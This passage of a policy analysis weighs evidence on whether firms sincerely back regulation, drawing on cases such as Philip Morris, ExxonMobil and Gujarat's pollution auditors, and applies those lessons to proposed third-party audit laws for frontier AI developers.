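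Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone's *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005) draws on the millions of internal documents that lawsuits had forced tobacco companies to release. It finds that Philip Morris supported regulation as part of a wider effort to repair its poor image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. Executives hoped that regulation would make the company look legitimate and responsible and improve its position in court.

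These documents are much better evidence than press releases, because staff wrote them for colleagues. But they record plans and arguments, not what every executive believed, and McDaniel and Malone finished their study four years before Congress acted. A company that wants legitimacy can also accept real restrictions, because it may need strict rules to convince the public that the rules mean something.

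The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 contained real restrictions. It let the FDA set standards for tobacco products and review new ones before sale. It also required larger health warnings, restricted marketing, and banned descriptions such as "light" and "mild" unless the FDA approved them. But it barred the FDA from banning cigarettes altogether or requiring their nicotine content to be zero, which protected the industry's survival.

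Philip Morris's largest rivals, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed the bill, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, so limits on advertising and new products could hurt its rivals more by making it harder for them to win its customers. Not every clause favoured Philip Morris, however. The law banned most flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol, the flavour of Lorillard's main brand, Newport.

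The rivals' opposition shows that they expected the law to hurt them, but not whether it did. A change in market share would not by itself show the law's effect either, because taxes, changing tastes and the decline of smoking affected sales in the same years.

Philip Morris's conduct after 2009 is also consistent with wanting regulation on its own terms. It did not join Reynolds and Lorillard when they challenged the law's marketing rules in court, but in 2015 it joined them in suing the FDA over guidance that would have required the agency to review some label changes.

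As with Medicare, the law had effects beyond the original bargain. In 2016 the FDA used its powers under the act to extend regulation to e-cigarettes and cigars. Philip Morris's motives did not limit what the agency could later do, because Congress had written the powers into law.

### ExxonMobil's carbon tax

ExxonMobil endorsed a carbon tax in January 2009, when its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said he preferred one to a cap-and-trade system. Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits. Congress was then preparing a cap-and-trade bill, so the endorsement may have been an attempt to steer legislators towards a law the company would find more tolerable. The bill failed in the Senate in 2010, but ExxonMobil continued to support a carbon tax.

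In 2021 reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative unit, posed as recruiters and secretly recorded Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington. Channel 4 News broadcast parts of the recording in June. McCoy said that a carbon tax was not going to happen and that supporting one gave the company a "talking point".

ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, condemned the remarks and apologised for them. He said they did not represent the company's position and that it was firmly committed to carbon pricing. McCoy apologised too. In 2018 the company had pledged $1 million to a campaign for a carbon tax, although that was a tiny sum for a company of its size.

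The recording is good evidence of how one well-placed lobbyist understood the policy, but weaker evidence about the company as a whole. McCoy believed he was discussing a job, so he had a reason to sound shrewd, and viewers saw only what the journalists selected. Others at ExxonMobil may have sincerely preferred a tax to more complicated rules.

Business groups softened their position on Medicare because a law was almost certain to pass. McCoy's remarks describe a different kind of insincerity, in which ExxonMobil could support a carbon tax because it had almost no chance of becoming law. Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency was similarly safe, because no such bill was before Congress.

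Continued support for a policy after the pressure falls is good evidence of sincerity only if the company would save money or trouble by dropping that support. ExxonMobil kept supporting the tax for more than a decade after the cap-and-trade bill failed, but doing so was almost no burden, so its persistence is weak evidence of sincerity.

### Supporting a rule because rivals would pay more

In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), the political scientist Amanda Kennard argues that firms may support climate regulation when it would burden their competitors more than themselves. On this view, a researcher who considers a rule's cost to a firm but not to its competitors will misjudge the firm's interests.

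Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule would cost a fairly clean power company $10 million a year and a dirtier rival $50 million. The rival has to raise its prices, and some of its customers move to the cleaner company, which earns an extra $15 million from them. The cleaner company ends up $5 million better off, so it would support the rule even if its managers did not care about the climate.

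This leads to the testable prediction that, among firms competing for the same customers, those with lower compliance costs should be more likely to support the rule. Economists studied a similar possibility for workplace safety and pollution rules in the 1980s, in work on "predation through regulation" that Swenson cites.

The approach is useful because it does not depend on secret documents. Its main limit is that it identifies firms with a commercial reason to support a rule but does not show that they supported it for that reason. For example, a power company may have low emissions because its managers cared about the climate and invested early.

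### Which methods work for AI developers

The older cases suggest four ways to separate preference from strategy. They overlap with several of the six tests applied to AI developers here, but the evidence available for AI is uneven:

| Method | Where it helped | Evidence on AI developers by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private documents | Lund's talk, NAM's minutes, Philip Morris's files | A few leaks and disclosures, such as OpenAI's 2022 white paper for EU officials |
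| Positions before a law looked likely | Business groups before November 1964 | Fairly good from 2023 onwards |
| Conduct after the pressure fell | The Chamber's postwar plan, Philip Morris's 2015 lawsuit | Almost none |
| Differences in cost between firms | Tobacco companies' positions on the 2009 act | Partial, since nobody yet knows what the audits will cost |

Private documents would help most, but historians often wait decades for them; in 2012, Broockman was using papers from the 1960s. Lawsuits can bring such papers out sooner, as they did with Philip Morris. For now, the published record contains nothing about audits as revealing as Lund's talk or the minutes of NAM's November meeting.

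OpenAI's record looks somewhat like the Chamber's, because the company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and endorsed an audit law in Illinois once the state was likely to pass some kind of AI law. Anthropic's position changed less, since it had given SB 1047 cautious support.

However, the comparison over time works much less well for AI than for Medicare. Broockman could attribute the change in 1964 to politics because nothing else important had changed. In 2026 the technology and the politics changed together, so a company could have taken the same positions in the same months whether it feared its models or legislators.

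Broockman's other method, comparing what someone tells different audiences at about the same time, avoids part of this problem. In May and early June 2026, OpenAI supported compliance audits both in Illinois and in its plan for Congress. That consistency counts slightly in its favour. But both statements were public, and OpenAI knew journalists would read them. What its lobbyists said in private meetings during those weeks would be far more informative.

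Cost differences are most useful for comparing the largest developers, because the audit laws mostly exempt the smaller ones that critics say OpenAI's proposals would burden. Anthropic already has outside evaluators in its offices, so by Kennard's argument it would support audits even if it had no concern for safety. The argument is less useful for explaining why Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block releases.

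The analogy also fails in a more basic way, because many people who run AI companies say they fear a catastrophe that would affect everyone, including themselves. Employers in 1935 did not think a lack of old-age insurance might kill them, and Philip Morris's executives could avoid the harm from cigarettes by not smoking. An AI executive who fears such a catastrophe could sincerely want a rule that slows all developers, yet refuse to slow down alone because a less careful rival would take the lead. From outside, this would look very much like wanting to burden competitors.

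Legislators can act without settling the question of motive. Mills wrote Byrnes's plan into law without needing to know whether Byrnes believed in it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed proposals for federal audits, and a legislator could put the stricter parts of each into one bill. The companies would then have to support the bill or explain what was wrong with ideas they had recommended.

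## Whether audits paid for by the audited company work

Under SB 315, and for the compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. If auditors hired this way rarely report anything unwelcome, a developer risks almost nothing by endorsing the audit, and legislators could enact the companies' own proposals and still get audits that every developer passes. No auditor has yet reported under either measure, but economists have tested the arrangement with pollution auditors in India, and New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023.

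### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has made highly polluting plants hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons each year and reports to the state regulator. During 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this system, with the regulator's help, for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

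Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant. This happened even though the existing rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

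At the reformed plants, four things changed:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

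Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the colleges to some ordinary plants, where auditors were not expecting re-checks. Comparing the two sets of readings shows how much the auditors had concealed:

| Plants | Readings over the legal limit, according to re-checks | According to auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 44% | About 16% |
| Reformed | About 39% | About 33% |

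The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary).

Nearly all of that reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues explain that plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to punishment, and the regulator seldom punished small violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities less than 10% of the time when the plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but more than 70% of the time when pollution was above ten times the limit.

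### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show what any one of them would achieve alone. Other comparisons in the data help a little:

| Finding | What it supports | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports became far more accurate | The package as a whole | Strong, from random assignment |
| Audit firms working under both systems reported more honestly at the reformed plants | Changing auditors' incentives, not just finding better auditors | Fairly strong |
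| Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began | Paying for accuracy | Weaker, because every reformed plant got it at once |
| Firms that had just had a re-check at an ordinary plant reported more accurately at such plants | Re-checks | Tentative |
| Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up | Serious penalties for what auditors find | Plausible, but not tested separately |

Nothing in the table isolates the effect of random assignment or central payment, the two changes that AI audit laws most obviously lack. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, which is sensible reasoning but not an experimental result. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one even if the money came from a central pool. Re-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee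 did not cover the work.

AI audits are harder to check than pollution audits in some respects. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later, but a second auditor cannot so easily confirm whether a safety chief has real power to delay a launch. However, AI auditors will have more reputation to lose, because they will be few and well known and some of their findings will be public. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in concentrated markets, but add that recent American experience shows it is not enough without oversight. AI auditors will probably not hide problems on the scale that Gujarat's auditors did, but they will have the same incentive to please the client.

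### New York City's hiring audits

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use for hiring or promotion. Every year, an employer must have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

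Few employers published anything at first. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so these figures do not show that the other employers broke it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit report cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool does not count. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law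 did not apply to them.

Some employers may also have hidden bad results. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law sets no limit on bias, but publishing a bad report could help someone sue for discrimination, which could cost the employer much more than the city's fines.

Later audits were more numerous but often uninformative. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Just over half of the audits reported at least one group whose success rate was less than four-fifths of the comparison group's, a common warning sign of discrimination. Employers therefore did not suppress every unflattering result.

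The bigger problem was that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If those applicants had all belonged to the group in question, 70% of the reported ratios could have fallen below four-fifths. If they had resembled the other applicants, 28% still could have. Some auditors used invented test data, including randomly generated scores. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the reports, because the city kept no central collection and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

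Enforcement was also poor. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

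Frontier developers will find it harder to argue that an audit law does not cover them, because SB 315 sets numerical thresholds for computing power and revenue, and everyone will know which large companies ought to publish a report. But developers have similar discretion over their safety frameworks. If they word their commitments as optional, an auditor can be as unable to identify a breach as the students were.

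### How much an AI auditor must see

The scale of four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 shows what an auditor needs to reach a given degree of confidence. Their cost estimates are very rough:

| Level | Main access | Time and cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Several versions of one system, through the interface customers use; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and actual practice |
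| 2 (moderate) | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; incident records; interviews across the company | Months; about $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 (high) | All models, including their internals; any system, process or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4 (very high) | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

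On this scale, a level 1 audit cannot establish whether a company follows its framework, because the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. A level 2 auditor could, for example, repeat some of the company's safety tests and confirm that managers followed the release procedure. SB 315 entitles the auditor to "reasonably necessary" materials, which could support a level 2 audit, but it sets no minimum depth, so a developer could comply through a few weeks of reading documents or several months of investigation. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to guaranteeing level 2, because its auditors would also have access to staff and systems.

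At the end of 2025, most outside evaluations were below level 1. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users get. They usually tested a model once, under a confidential contract, and paid little attention to how the company made decisions. Many depended on the company's goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models was one of the first assessments to reach level 1.

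The embedded evaluations of autumn 2026 have improved on this. OpenAI's pilot gives some assessors access to data and internal models that most evaluators lacked a year earlier, but it does not reach level 2 because it limits conversations with staff.

Many of the paper's contributors would benefit from more auditing. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, which promotes auditing. Others work at the AI model evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, the product testing and certification company UL Solutions, and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard for AI. Their interest is a reason for caution about the paper's preference for private auditors over government ones. It is less of a reason to doubt the paper's proposals for tighter controls on auditors or its criticism of current practice, which includes work by some of the contributors' own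 organisations.

### Too few auditors, too few clients

In other industries, auditing rules often treat a client as a potential threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that specialist AI auditors could stay below such a threshold, because there are so few frontier developers. Large accounting or consulting firms could do so more easily, but many would need to bring in specialists, and some sell AI services that give them another conflict of interest.

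Many experts have their own conflicts of interest because they recently worked for AI companies or still own shares in them. Excluding them all could leave too few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Recent employees could work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor with no such ties. This is a reasonable compromise, but a lead auditor who lacks the technical skill to check a specialist's work would provide little protection.

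The shortage also limits how far legislators can copy the Gujarat experiment. The state had 42 certified audit firms in the first year, enough for random assignment to produce real variety. If only three organisations can assess a frontier developer and one of them already works closely with it, a lottery between the other two will not add much independence. Still, when the Gujarat researchers offered a fee that covered the work, more auditors volunteered than the study needed. Secure funding might draw more people into AI auditing too.

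### Comparing the laws with the Gujarat reform

Neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act reproduces the Gujarat package, although the federal bill's assessment by an IVO comes closer:

| Gujarat reform | SB 315 | IVO assessment under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Developer chooses | Developer chooses from a licensed list |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Developer pays; fee cannot depend on the result | Developer hires the IVO |
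| Random, unannounced re-checks | None required | None at random, but officials can order an extra assessment |
| Higher pay for accuracy | None | IVO can lose its licence if models it approved prove unsafe |

The Illinois ban on result-dependent fees does not stop an auditor from wanting next year's contract. The risk of losing its licence gives an IVO a better incentive not to be lenient, but this works only if someone discovers the mistake. That might take years and happen only after a disaster, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could expect a re-check within a couple of weeks.

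The laws differ more on who sees the findings. Federal officials would get the IVO's report directly, while Illinois officials may get only a redacted one. Gujarat's regulator received complete reports but distrusted them so much that it barely read them.

The size of the penalties matters too. More honest auditing makes a problem more likely to come to light, but it changes a company's behaviour only if exposure is expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would lose $20 million by delaying a launch to repair a weak safeguard that its framework requires. A $1 million fine, the maximum in Illinois for a first violation, would be too small to justify the repair even if the auditor were certain to report the problem. If the report also created a 30% chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit, the expected loss would be $31 million, and the developer would do better to make the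 repair.

### The case for limits

AI developers have good reasons to restrict what auditors can take away. At least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. An auditor who works for several developers could also carry ideas from one to another, even by accident, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing some information.

Companies negotiating a merger protect confidential data by having a small team examine it in an isolated "clean room" and keeping that team away from commercial decisions the data could influence. AI developers could give auditors access in the same way, or issue them monitored computers. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested secure hardware that hides the auditor's tests from the company and the model from the auditor, but so far only on small systems.

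These security concerns justify controls on copying and on who enters the building, but they don't justify letting the developer choose the auditor, pay it directly or decide which findings state officials may read. Trade secrets are a good reason to redact a public report, but a weaker one to withhold the same passages from a regulator that can keep them confidential.

The shortage of auditors is a better argument for starting slowly. A rushed requirement could fill the market with firms that sell cheap, superficial audits, as happened in Gujarat. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a legislature could start with those companies and extend the requirement to others later. Money should not be the main obstacle. At about $1 million each, level 2 audits of five developers would cost around $5 million a year. A company just over the Illinois revenue threshold would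 spend about 0.2% of its revenue on its audit.

### Changes a developer could support

A developer that wants audits to find real problems could ask legislators for several changes, most of which would cost it little unless it had something to hide:

- **Assignment by a public office.** The office would choose from a list of qualified auditors and keep each one in place for several years, since learning how a developer works takes time. The developer could reject a name for a stated security reason.
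- **Payment from a common fund.** Illinois will already collect fees from large developers to help run its law, so it could collect the auditors' fees in the same way.
- **Random re-checks.** A second auditor would repeat part of the work without warning, starting with things that are easy to verify, such as test results and access logs.
- **Complete reports for the state.** The first version of the Illinois amendment came close to this before legislators changed it.
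- **A minimum depth.** The law could require level 2 for the largest developers and make every report state its level, so that readers do not mistake a few weeks of document review for a full investigation.
- **A permanent public archive.** This would stop companies from replacing an old report with a more flattering one.

Anthropic already favours pooled or government funding, but there is no public sign that it asked Illinois to adopt such a system. Both Anthropic and OpenAI could back these changes while Congress is still considering the FRONTIER Act. Support for random re-checks would be especially informative, because they would place little burden on an honest developer and remove much of the advantage of hiring a lenient auditor.
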